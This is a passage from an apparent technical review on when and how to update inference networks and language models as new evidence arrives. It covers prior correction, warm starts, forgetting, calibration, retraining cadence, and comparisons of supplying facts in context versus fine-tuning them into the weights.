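The difference between the older and newer models does not isolate the effect of an outdated training set, because the newer models are also more capable in general and nobody tested a newer model that lacked the paper. The task also required invention and experimental work. The people who invented SDPO had not read about it either, so a low score for Sol or Fable 5 reflects weakness in those skills as well as missing evidence. Knowing the method was not enough for the newer models to carry it out.

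One part of the study does hold the weights constant. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper and reran the task, and Owen and Bye report that the model still did not match the original result. This suggests that a frozen model may fail to use evidence in its context. However, this is one model on one task, and a fair test would need a third condition, in which developers train the same model further on the paper. A later section covers experiments that compare giving language models evidence in context with training them on it.

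### New cases and new kinds

Frozen predictors use new evidence well when it describes another example of something their training covered thoroughly and everything relevant fits in the query. Weather meets both conditions unusually well. A hurricane in 2025 obeys the same physics as the nearly 5,000 storms in WeatherNext Cyclones' training data. WeatherNext 3 treats the next six hours as depending only on the previous twelve, so two snapshots are meant to contain all the relevant information. Predicting a protein with many known relatives is similar. Chemists asking about an unfamiliar reaction usually have a harder problem, because nobody knows in advance which of ten years of results belong in the query.

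Frozen predictors do worse with evidence about a new kind of thing, such as a ligand that binds in an unfamiliar way, or with evidence whose meaning has changed since training. AIFS had no input indicating that the analysis now came from a different cycle. A predictor that reads text, as the Scientist AI would, could at least receive a description of the change, although it might not adjust its predictions correctly.

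None of these cases involves a new law of nature. The closest is Cycle 50r1, in which the relation between the input and the atmosphere changed but the atmosphere did not. The evidence that new laws would be hard to absorb therefore comes from that analogy and from artificial experiments such as Feder and Urbanke's scrambled sequences, where longer contexts did not help.

Frozen weights also don't account for all of the error on new kinds of cases, because a retrained network struggles with them too. AIFS v2 had five months of data from the new cycle and was still weak over Arctic sea ice. If a laboratory has made a dozen measurements of a new class of material, adding them to the training data may help little more than putting them in the query. Frozen weights probably add the most error later, when enough examples exist for a network to learn the new pattern but nobody has yet trained one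 on them.

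## How is an inference network updated when new evidence arrives, and how often should it be?

An inference network often doesn't need updating when new evidence arrives. If the new data resemble the data it learned to interpret, a user can put them in the query without changing the weights. Developers need to retrain the network when something behind the training has changed, such as the model of how the data arise or the set of hypotheses. They can retrain from scratch or use a method that takes less compute, but such methods tend to accumulate errors or make the network forget what it learned earlier. The best interval between retrainings depends on the resources each one takes, including checks on the new version, and on how quickly the old version goes out of date.

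### When the weights can stay as they are

Most research on this question concerns simulation-based inference. Its networks, like prior-data fitted networks, learn from artificial data, but they return a posterior for the unknown quantities behind the data instead of a prediction. A program called a simulator generates the data from assumed values of those quantities. For the laboratory that wants to know how often its synthesis succeeds, the simulator would draw a success rate from the prior and generate a run of successes and failures. After training, the network would turn any real run into a posterior for the rate.

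Training an inference network takes far more computation than using it. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) describes a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each needing a separate estimate of carbon dioxide. Conventional methods repeat a long calculation for every dataset, and trained networks are typically at least a hundred times faster. Retraining after each measurement would lose that speed advantage.

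A laboratory that adds 40 trials to an earlier 20 should give the same network all 60 results. According to *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), the network's approximation holds only over the range of cases its training simulator can generate. If the simulated runs had between 10 and 100 trials, a log of 60 is safe, but a log of 5,000 may not be.

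Stray data can break this condition too. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, studied a network that analyses how fast people make simple choices. One quantity it estimates is the time a person needs to see the stimulus and move a hand. That time must be shorter than the fastest reaction in the data, so a single accidental key press can distort this estimate and the others. The original simulator never produced accidental presses. Wu and colleagues retrained the network on simulations that included extreme values, and it then tolerated a much larger share of bad data.

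The Scientist AI's weights would also reflect D_n, so every new record changes what the next version should encode, even if the record fits the current version's assumptions and can go into a query in the meantime.

### When only the prior changes

Suppose developers trained a network on the assumption that 10% of the compounds in a library block the enzyme, and a later survey finds that 30% do. The network's answer after one positive test, one third, is now wrong. Nobody has to retrain it, because the old answer needs only a correction for the new prior:

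new posterior ∝ old posterior × (new prior / old prior).

The old answer put the odds that the compound is a blocker at 1 to 2. The prior odds have risen from 1 to 9 to 3 to 7, a factor of about 3.86, so the new odds are about 0.5 × 3.86 = 1.93 to 1, a probability of 66%. Recomputing from scratch gives the same result, since 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for "blocker", 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "not a blocker", and 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 66%.

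Correcting for a new prior is harder with many continuous unknowns, where the network produces samples from the posterior instead of a list of probabilities. Reweighting fails if few samples lie where the new prior is concentrated. *PriorGuide* (2025) describes a method that applies the correction while a diffusion model generates the samples, which it does by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The method relies on an approximation at each step.

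Zhao, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *Spectra*, showed that certain changes of prior need no approximation. If the ratio of new to old prior has a particular bell-shaped or exponential form, querying the frozen network at a shifted position and noise level gives the exact correction. Sums of such ratios cover more complicated changes. On six benchmarks, the method stayed accurate under large changes of prior and drew samples 2.4 to 3.2 times faster than a strengthened version of PriorGuide.

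These corrections could also incorporate new data. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) suggests using the posterior from one batch of data as the prior for the next, without retraining. The weights would stay frozen, but something outside the network would have to store the latest posterior.

Developers can also prepare for changes in advance. In *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a family of priors and simulators, with an extra input that indicates which one applies. A user can then switch assumptions at query time. In one experiment, they compared 162,000 posteriors from 8,100 variations of prior and data and 20 separately trained networks. The approach works best when the alternatives behave alike. For very different simulators, Elsemüller and colleagues recommend a larger network, more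 simulations and longer training. The approach also covers only the changes that developers anticipated.

All of these methods work only if the old prior gave the new possibilities some weight. Suppose the chemists discover that their success rate depends on humidity, but the simulator assumed a single fixed rate. The old posterior doesn't cover the effect of humidity, so correcting it won't help, and the developers have to write a new simulator and train on it.

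### Full retraining and cheaper substitutes

The most thorough option is to train a new network from random weights on the new simulator or the enlarged dataset, so that it inherits no errors from the previous version. This takes minutes or hours for the statistical models that Zammit-Mangion and colleagues review, but it can take months for a large language model. Training the open model BLOOM took nearly four months on several hundred graphics processors and used 433 megawatt-hours of energy.

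A warm start instead begins from the previous version's weights, in the hope that most of what the network learned still applies. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) proposes this for simulations of many interacting individuals, which are slow to run. When the simulator changes, the method continues training the old network on a limited number of new simulations. A later section discusses whether a safety argument for the old version still holds after a warm start.

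That method combines the warm start with sequential refinement. It runs the new simulations in rounds, adds each round to the training data, and corrects the training objective for how it chose the simulations. The first round draws from the prior. In sequential methods of this kind, later rounds concentrate on parameter values that are more probable under the current estimate, so fewer simulations are wasted on implausible ones. The network becomes accurate for the one dataset that guided the refinement but may get worse on others.

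Updating only the last layer takes even less computation. Rochussen and Fortuin, whose network accepts data in batches, explain in an appendix why they cannot update the whole network once the old data are gone. The posterior over each layer's weights depends on the outputs of the layers below, so revising the lower layers means passing all the data, old and new, through them again. They therefore leave the lower layers unchanged and update the last one, for which an exact formula exists. In effect, the network can combine its existing concepts in new ways but cannot learn new ones. They report that this works well in practice but gets worse as networks get deeper, because a smaller share of the weights changes.

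Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*. They divide a model's unknowns into blocks and train networks only for the blocks that are slow to compute. A conventional sampling algorithm handles the rest, and the networks and the sampler alternate, each using the other's latest values. One network can serve every block of the same kind, so data from a new school or bicycle station need no retraining. In principle, changing one part of the model would require retraining only the network for that part.

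The first test modelled the mathematics scores of 256,416 pupils in 10,820 schools across 54 countries, with 21,757 unknowns, and compared the networks with an exact method. A classifier trained to tell the networks' samples from the exact method's was right 50.8% of the time on the model's global quantities, barely better than guessing. On all the unknowns together it was right 76.4% of the time, so some differences remained. The exact method was 10.4 times faster. The networks are more useful when exact updates are slow or impossible. In a model of New York bicycle rentals, the semi-amortized method was more than three times as efficient as Stan, a standard program for sampling posteriors, in the larger tests.

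### How errors build up

Developers can also update the network without the old data by using each approximate posterior as the prior for the next batch. This would lose nothing if the posteriors were exact, but errors in the approximations carry over to later updates.

Suppose that after the first positive test a network puts the odds of "blocker" at 0.4 instead of the correct 0.5. The second positive test multiplies the odds by 4.5, giving 1.8 instead of 2.25, so the network gives a probability of 64% instead of 69%. The odds are still 20% too low because new evidence does not remove the old error, and each update may add another. If each of ten updates made the odds 20% too low, the final odds would be about a ninth of the correct value, and a true probability of 69% would come out as about 19%. If the errors were as often too high as too low, they would partly cancel, and the final odds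 would typically be wrong by a factor of about two.

da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita (2024), in *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets*, analysed this for generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio helped to introduce. A GFlowNet builds an object such as an evolutionary tree step by step, and training makes the probability of each finished object match a target, here its posterior probability. In the streaming version, the old network and the new data together define the target for the new network, so nobody has to revisit the old data. da Silva and colleagues proved that the new network's error is at most the error of the latest round of training plus the error it inherits. The inherited part matters little when the new batch is large enough to dominate the posterior.

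da Silva and colleagues simulated DNA for groups of 7, 9 and 11 species, trained a network on 1,000 letters per species, and then updated it with 100 more. The update took 45% to 48% as long as training from scratch on all the data and was about as accurate, but accuracy declined over a longer series of updates. They attribute the decline mainly to the posterior becoming concentrated on fewer trees, which makes it harder to learn, but they did not test that explanation. They suggest that a network may eventually have to be restored to an earlier version or retrained on all the data. The method could not handle adding a new species, which changes the set of possible trees.

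Stevenson and colleagues derived a similar bound for their alternating method, which reuses its own approximate draws. If one full pass through the blocks adds an average error of D nats, the error after t passes is at most tD. With D = 0.001 and 20 passes, no probability would be off by more than 0.1. But they constructed cases in which an arbitrarily small average error leads to an almost entirely wrong final answer. The networks in these cases are inaccurate only in rare situations, but their errors keep the sampler from leaving those situations. Their tests on real data showed no such failure.

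### Forgetting

Repeated warm starts can also cause catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data alone adjusts whichever weights reduce the current error, including weights the network needs for older kinds of data. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) measured this forgetting and tested several remedies in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*.

Real observations come without the true values of the unknowns, so Mishra and colleagues could not train on them in the ordinary way. They used a self-consistency loss, which relies on a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

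p(data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(θ | data).

The left side does not depend on the unknown θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. In the enzyme example, the correct posterior gives 0.09 / (1/3) = 0.27 for "blocker" and 0.18 / (2/3) = 0.27 for "not a blocker". If a network wrongly reported 50% for each, the two values would be 0.18 and 0.36. The loss is the variance of the logarithm of the right side across values of θ, which is zero for the correct posterior and about 0.12 for the wrong one.

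Mishra and colleagues trained a network on simulations, then trained it further with this loss on one dataset after another. They tested it on all the datasets, using Stan's posteriors as the reference and the network without the further training as the baseline. Their first experiment used linear regression on one simulated dataset and nine real ones, on subjects as different as house prices, diabetes and superconductors. Training on each dataset in turn caused severe forgetting and left the network worse than if it had not been updated.

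One remedy was replay, which mixes some old data into each later round of training. Keeping a single subset of 100 observations from each dataset prevented the forgetting and gave the most accurate posteriors of the methods tested for continual use. A second remedy, elastic weight consolidation, stores no old data. It estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier datasets and penalises changes to the important ones. This reduced forgetting, but the final results were only slightly better than the baseline. A penalty strength of 100 was too weak, 1,000 worked best, and 10,000 and 100,000 did nearly as well. Adding the penalty to replay helped little, and at a strength of 100,000 it made the results worse.

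The second experiment used air passenger numbers between 15 European countries and the United States, one country at a time. A replay store of data from eight countries, chosen by a clustering algorithm to be diverse, was enough to prevent forgetting. Seven also worked well, and accuracy began to fall at six. With only two or three countries stored, combining replay with the penalty still beat the baseline.

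In the third experiment, on eight sets of reaction-time data and one simulated set, the network forgot little even without a remedy. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the datasets were too similar to overwrite one another. In all of them, people answered correctly 90% to 95% of the time, and average response times were between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds. If that explanation is right, warm starts are riskiest for a predictor that covers many sciences, where one month's new evidence may be about proteins and the next month's about alloys. Replay should be easy for the Scientist AI, since its developers would keep all of D_n anyway. The self-consistency loss may be harder to use, because it works best with explicit formulas for the prior and for the probability of the data, which the broad scientific literature does not supply.

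### Is the updated network still calibrated?

An updated network's posteriors can have plausible means and still be far too narrow. Simulation-based calibration is a standard test for this. For the success-rate network, a tester draws a rate from the prior, say 0.3, and simulates 60 trials with it. The network then produces 99 samples from its posterior, and the tester counts how many fall below 0.3. If the network is correct, every count from 0 to 99 should be equally common over many repetitions, because the true rate and the samples come from the same distribution. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true rate too often lies above or below nearly all the samples, and the counts pile up near 0 and 99.

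The test averages over the whole prior, which may include many situations the laboratory will never meet. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a small region of bad answers can go unnoticed. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that starts from the real data. The tester draws a rate from the network's posterior for the 60 real trials, simulates 60 more trials with that rate, and gives the network all 120. The counts should again be even. This also tests updating directly, because the posterior from the first 60 trials is the prior for the next 60.

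Säilynoja and colleagues applied both tests to networks for two models of human decision-making. Both networks passed the ordinary test. In the data-conditional test on two real datasets, the first network had minor problems on one dataset. The second network's estimates of one unknown, the average time the brain takes to encode what a person sees, were badly miscalibrated on both datasets. The test takes seconds with a trained network, so it is practical to run after an update.

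A correct network should pass both tests, but passing doesn't prove that a network is correct. Säilynoja and colleagues note that a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior can pass the ordinary test if the tester looks only at the unknowns. In the same way, a network that ignores the new batch after a failed update can pass the data-conditional test. Including a quantity that depends on the data, such as the probability of the data given the unknowns, exposes the fault. Both tests use data from the simulator, so they check whether the network computes the posterior correctly, but not whether the simulator matches the world. A predictor that answers questions about all of science will need other tests as well.

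### How often to retrain

The retraining cadence is a trade-off between paying for new versions and using an old one. Let C be the cost of one retraining. Suppose that the daily cost of outdated answers starts at zero and grows at a rate s, so that after t days it is st. Over an interval of T days, outdated answers cost sT²/2 in total. Adding C and dividing by T gives the average daily cost:

C/T + sT/2.

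Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The derivative, −C/T² + s/2, is zero at

T = √(2C/s).

If retraining costs 100 and the daily cost of staleness grows by 2 each day, the best interval between retrainings is 10 days. The average cost is then 20 a day, half for retraining and half for staleness. If checking each version costs another 300, the cost of a release quadruples to 400, but the best interval only doubles, to 20 days.

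| Days between retrainings | Average daily cost without checks | Average daily cost with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 85 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | 25 | 40 |
| 40 | 42.5 | 50 |

A rough estimate of C and s is enough to choose the interval, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the average cost by 25%.

The formula also shows when a cheaper training method is worthwhile. Suppose a warm start cuts the cost of training from 100 to 45, roughly the saving in da Silva and colleagues' experiments. If there are no checks, the best interval between updates falls from 10 days to 6.7. If checks add 300 to the cost of each update, it falls only from 20 days to 18.6. When checks make up most of the cost, a risky shortcut in training does little to keep the network up to date.

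The formula makes several doubtful assumptions, including that retraining is instantaneous. If training and checking take L days, each version is already L days out of date at release, which adds sL to the daily cost however often developers retrain. In the example, a three-day delay would add 6 a day, and a four-month delay would add about 240.

The growth rate s is rarely constant either. Estimating a fixed success rate from n trials adds about 1/(2n) nats of loss per prediction. If the laboratory records k more trials a day and nobody puts them in the queries, an outdated predictor's extra loss after t days is about kt/(2n²), as long as kt is small compared with n. The loss grows steadily, as the formula assumes, but s is inversely proportional to n², so the best interval between updates is proportional to n. That suggests retraining whenever the dataset has grown by a fixed percentage,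 with shorter intervals for young fields. Putting new results in the queries also lowers s and lengthens the interval.

In some cases retraining may never be worthwhile, because the loss from using a stale model levels off before it is large enough to justify the expense. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) derives upper bounds on the optimal number of retrainings, which can show whether retraining is worth considering.

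The formula fails most clearly after a sudden discovery. Suppose that on day 3 of the 10-day schedule somebody finds that a common assay gives false results, and outdated answers now cost an extra 50 a day. Waiting until day 10 would add 350, more than the cost of three retrainings. A better rule is to retrain as soon as the daily cost of outdated answers reaches the long-run average cost, which is 20 in the example. If the daily cost grows steadily, that happens on day 10, as in the formula. After the discovery the daily cost is 56, so the developers should retrain at once.

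Retraining on new evidence only helps if it removes the loss caused by outdated weights. A single report among millions of records may barely change the weights, and adding a correction to every relevant query would then work sooner and perhaps better. Developers also have to notice the loss and estimate its size. *When to retrain a machine learning model* bases the best schedule on the model's future performance, which developers have to forecast from its past performance, but past performance gives little warning of a discovery.

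## Can material supplied at query time replace learning in the weights?

Material supplied at query time can replace learning in the weights for most individual facts and many methods, as long as software finds the right material and the network reasons well with it. In several direct comparisons, language models did better with new information in their context than after training on the same information, but these comparisons used fairly small models and modest amounts of new information. The case for updating the weights is stronger when a pattern is spread over more data than a query can hold, or when a network keeps misreading evidence in its context.

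### Ways around the weights

The simplest way to give a frozen network new evidence is to put whole documents before the question in a long context. As the network reads, it computes intermediate numbers for each word or piece of a word, and these numbers disappear when the query ends.

Retrieval handles document collections too large to fit in the model's context. Software splits the collection into chunks, ranks them by the words they share with the question or by similarity of meaning, and copies the top few into the context. A laboratory can add, correct or delete a document at any time without changing the model's weights.

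An evolving prompt is a set of instructions that software rewrites as results come in. One method, GEPA, has a language model analyze its mistakes, then tests several rewritten prompts and keeps the one that scores best. Another, ACE, maintains a playbook by adding or removing individual entries.

A compressed context is a shorter substitute for documents, such as a summary. The Cartridges method instead compresses the documents into a block of intermediate numbers. It adjusts the block until the frozen network, given only the block, answers questions much as it would after reading the documents.

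Unlike all of these, test-time training changes some of the weights while the model is in use. Some versions undo the change after each input, and others keep it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how research on continual learning has expanded from weight updates before release to this range of methods.

A memoryless predictor could use any method that leaves its weights unchanged, with the scaffold storing the documents, prompts or blocks. A later section covers how this affects safety.

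### The frozen novice

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue that a frozen model with a growing store of notes never becomes an expert. They cite a classic study in which physics novices grouped problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by principles, such as conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues argue that becoming an expert means reorganising knowledge, not storing more examples. A frozen model starts every session with the same weights, so if someone removes its notes, it performs exactly as it did before it had any. They call this the frozen novice problem.

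Their theorem concerns new combinations of known ideas. Suppose a laboratory uses 40 additives and wants to predict the effect of every mixture of two. There are N = 780 pairs. The store contains results for n of them, and the frozen model answers those perfectly. On the other pairs it reasons from whatever examples software retrieves, and its accuracy is at most a. Its overall accuracy is then at most

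n/N + (1 − n/N) × a.

If a is 50% and the laboratory wants 90% overall, it needs results for at least 624 of the 780 pairs. With 80 additives, it needs at least 2,528 of 3,160. The number of results needed grows with the square of the number of additives.

A system that learns the underlying rule could need far fewer examples. If the rule belongs to a family of complexity d, a suitable learner reaches an error of at most δ, with probability at least 1 − β, from a number of examples on the order of

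(d × log(1/δ) + log(1/β)) / δ.

The number of additives appears only through d. For example, Xu and colleagues use a rule that multiplies two numbers, adds an unknown constant c and takes the remainder after division by a prime. If the prime is 101 and the rule turns 12 and 9 into 15, then c must be 8, because 12 × 9 is 108, which leaves a remainder of 7. That one example therefore determines the rule's output for every other pair.

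The conclusion depends on *a*, the frozen model's accuracy on unseen pairs. If *a* reaches 80%, the laboratory needs only 390 stored results, and if it reaches 90%, weight updates no longer have any advantage under the theorem. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose measuring *a* for each task. If the outcomes follow no rule, neither approach can predict the missing pairs.

I think the weak point is the comparison, which sets the measured performance of a frozen network against an ideal learner that already knows the right family of rules. A frozen model that recognised the multiplication rule could also work out c from one example in its context. An exact Bayesian reasoner would gain nothing from moving the evidence into its weights, so the theorem describes what is lost when a network conditions badly on its context. This doesn't settle whether real training does any better.

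Context windows are growing, and a model that sees more examples may generalise better from them, but Xu and colleagues cite evidence that models stop making effective use of extra text at around 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), even with windows of 128,000. They accept that language models can work out rules from examples in a prompt, but point out that the resulting skill is lost when the examples are removed. They also accept that a rule written in a note can generalise perfectly, although the model still depends on software to fetch it. If a system learns from experience which notes to fetch, they count that as lasting learning, even if its makers call it something else.

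Dependence on notes matters less for a scientific predictor than it may seem, because the scaffold can supply them with every query. What matters in practice is the predictor's accuracy with the notes, and Xu and colleagues have not compared this with its accuracy after weight updates, using a leading model and equal computing budgets.

### Training on a fact and reading it

Real training often falls well short of the ideal learner. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either by fine-tuning the model on it or by putting it in the context.

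One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities. The training text might say that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the test question would ask who directed it. With the whole dataset in context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong because it tended to answer with names that had appeared as answers in training. The advantage of context over fine-tuning was smaller for comparisons between nonsense creatures and large for simple syllogisms.

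A richer test used descriptions of 110 categories of animals and objects, with every noun, verb and adjective replaced by an invented word. Fine-tuning did better than chance at reversing statements, perhaps because related facts supported the same conclusion, but supplying the descriptions in context still did moderately better overall. When the model was told only a category's parent category, neither method helped much.

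Lampinen and colleagues then narrowed the gap by having the model read the documents in context and write rephrasings and inferences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data often matched or beat putting the original documents in the context. So the original data already contained the information, but ordinary fine-tuning did not make it easy to use. Developers of a Scientist AI could do something similar between versions, if they had a way to check the inferences first. The experiments covered only one model, now old, and used mostly invented facts.

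### Twenty facts, one after another

A fact learned in the weights also has to survive later training. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts in sequence. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required the model to use the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

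An answer passed lenient grading if it stated the relevant fact, but passed strict grading only if it reached the right conclusion, here that the vessel would melt. After training on one repeated statement, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the model could often recite a fact without reasoning from it. Training on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. Eight times as much training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve reasoning.

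After training on all twenty facts, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of strict questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. The difference depended on how the researchers trained the later facts. In a separate experiment, accuracy on an original fact was 44% to 48% after the model trained on ten later facts with varied examples, and 8% to 9% after it trained on them with repeated statements, regardless of how the original had been trained.

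Traces of the lost facts remained in the model. For facts it could no longer use in any answer, the log-probability of the original statement kept a median of 69% of its gain from training. Most of the wrong answers contained a fact from later in the sequence. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports a related separation between learning and retrieval, in which the form of earlier training affects how a model later retrieves new facts.

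The untrained model did far better when the researchers put the fact in its prompt, with 91% correct under lenient grading. Twenty rounds of varied training also damaged other abilities. Accuracy on a set of general questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%, and strict accuracy on using unrelated new facts supplied in the prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. A careless weight update can therefore make supplying facts in the prompt less effective.

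These facts contradicted what the model already knew, which makes them hard to learn. The experiment did not control the size of each weight change, and it tested quick successive updates rather than full retraining on D_n'.

### When retrieval misses

Retrieval can be more accurate than storing facts in the weights, but this depends on how the index is built. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) compares the two on questions about obscure subjects that the models could not already answer. When the index held clean single sentences, models answered 97% to 99% correctly with retrieval and 82% to 90% with facts in the weights. The order reversed when the index held larger chunks of text, as it often does in commercial systems. Keyword search then found the answer for 80% of questions, and the model answered 74% correctly. With search by similarity of meaning, it answered only 41% correctly.

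Retrieval also made queries longer, up to 827 tokens compared with 75. The extra tokens are trivial for one question but add up for a fact that a predictor needs millions of times.

Even perfect retrieval can put conflicting material in the same context. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) analyses a simplified one-layer network that reads examples from several tasks in a row. If the first task has a slope of 2 and the second a slope of 4, with equally many examples of each, the network predicts a slope of about 3 for the second task in the limit of long training and many examples. Adding more examples of both does not remove the error. Full-size networks can use labels and wording to tell tasks apart, so the result shows a risk of mixed contexts but does not measure how badly current models handle them.

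### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods under one protocol, using Qwen3-8B in every experiment but the last. GEPA and ACE change only the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) train on correct answers, and SDFT also pulls the model's behaviour towards that of its previous version. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, reinforces attempts that score above the average for the same question. The study's version of SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The other two methods are Cartridges and a form of test-time training that resets after every input.

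The model trains on a series of stages, and researchers test it on all of them after each one. The results form a forgetting matrix, in which R(i, j) is the accuracy on stage j after training on stage i. Suppose a model scores 70% on the first of three stages right after training on it and 50% at the end, while its score on the second stays at 60%. Its backward transfer, the average change on earlier stages, is (−20 + 0) / 2 = −10 points. Forward transfer measures how much training on earlier stages improves performance on a stage the model hasn't trained on yet.

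| What changes between stages | Test | What worked best | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting level on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance and then lost nearly all of it |
| Some facts | Wikipedia, November 2025 to February 2026 | GEPA gained most on changed facts, and GRPO gained without losing unchanged ones | SDFT and SDPO lost accuracy on unchanged facts |
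| Slow trends | Company filings from 2015 to 2020 | SDFT and Cartridges predicted later years best | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on later years |
| The results of the model's own actions | Chains of up to ten tasks in an email program | ACE and fine-tuning both beat their baselines | Success approached zero on the longest chains |

The domain test may overstate forgetting in prompt-based methods. Each stage gave the model 500 examples, and GEPA and ACE had to carry a single evolving prompt from one subject to the next. A scaffold could instead keep a separate prompt for each subject and choose between them. Wrongly formatted answers also scored zero, so some of the measured forgetting may have been of the answer format rather than the subject knowledge.

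The Wikipedia test used four snapshots, dated 20 November, 1 December, 1 January and 1 February. For each interval, the researchers used 500 changed facts for training and tested the model on 50 changed and 50 unchanged ones. GEPA's score on changed facts reached 0.24 out of 1 in the last interval, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. However, many of the edits only changed formatting. When the researchers removed those and gave partial credit, the drop in scores on unchanged facts largely disappeared. The model then learned almost nothing new with ordinary fine-tuning or SDFT, while scores with GRPO and SDPO rose to about 0.22 in the last interval, with SDPO's baseline at 0.17.

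The filings test was to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. With only 50 test filings per year, the standard error for a single year is about 7 points, so small differences between methods mean little. In the email test, ACE raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised Qwen3-8B's success from zero to 40.0%, but the two gains are not directly comparable because the methods used different models and different sources of experience.

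The researchers conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. They did not test ordinary retrieval, though, which is the obvious way to keep up with edits to an encyclopedia. Their results therefore show more about the limits of fitting every lesson into one prompt than about supplying evidence at query time in general.

### Learning from experience in one environment

A newer comparison, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), keeps the full record of past attempts in context. It tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository, a database and a simulated laboratory. The model was scored on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones.

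Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Its best result with past attempts in context was 49.4%. GRPO updates to the weights raised the success rate from 28.8% to 37.0%, while SDPO updates lowered it slightly to 27.1%. Combining context with GRPO gave the highest average, 51.6%. In the simulated laboratory, where the tasks were to measure temperatures and melting points, the corresponding figures were 15.6% without learning, 53.2% with context, 31.8% with GRPO and 58.1% with both.

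Agents with past attempts in context made fewer redundant lookups, but on database tasks they also increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking. A scaffold might achieve the same with a fixed rule that requires a check. GRPO would be a poor fit for the Scientist AI in any case, because it rewards a model for the results of its actions, which the rule on consequence-invariant training appears to exclude.

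The experiment favours context in that three of the environments had only 21 or 22 tasks, which is little to train on. On the largest set, 44 database tasks, GRPO alone and context alone did about equally well.

### Test-time training and slow consolidation

Test-time training could in principle combine quick learning with a short context, but results so far are mixed. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model updated its weights while reading a document and then answered questions with only the last part of the document in view. Restricting the view lowered a 27-billion-parameter model's score on one retrieval test by 47 points, and the updates recovered essentially none of that loss. After a single update on a new fact, the model did no better than if it had never seen the fact.

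Other researchers want to make weight updates rarer and more selective. In *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose a core model with a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for past experience. The system learns quickly by retrieving from long-term memory and occasionally trains the core model on replayed experience, a step they call consolidation. They expect that without consolidation, the long-term memory would keep growing or the system would lose information as it compresses its notes. The paper does not test a complete system.

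*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds the condition that only repeatedly verified patterns should enter the weights. This suits science, where a surprising result could stay in the store until another laboratory replicated it. Xu and colleagues also want records of where each lesson came from, saved versions for undoing bad updates, and tests that block an update if it harms other abilities.

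In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose which of its 28 layers to update after reading each passage. The training rewarded it for learning the new passage and penalised it for forgetting old ones. After 100 passages, the model answered 20.5% of questions about earlier passages correctly, against 1.3% for a previous method. But the original model, which had never seen the passages, did better, answering 28.2% correctly.

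The method did better on long documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. It scored 42.3% after writing each document into the weights, compared with 38.0% for a model with the document in context and 32.5% for one with no document. This is some evidence that a model can use a long text better from its weights than from its context, but the test had only 40 documents. On 20 longer documents, the advantage over context shrank to 1.5 points.

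The Scientist AI's periodic retraining is already a slow form of consolidation. Unlike a self-consolidating model, its predictor would not choose what to learn or change its own weights between releases.

### Facts, methods and new concepts

Individual facts are the easiest thing to keep outside the weights. A new melting point, a corrected measurement or a retraction can go into a store that people can inspect and edit. The main danger is failing to look up a fact, especially when nobody realises it is relevant. For example, a chemist using an old result may not think to check for faults in the assay behind it. A network that had learned about such a fault might take it into account without anyone looking it up, although O'Neill and colleagues' results show that it might only be able to recite the fact without being able to use it.

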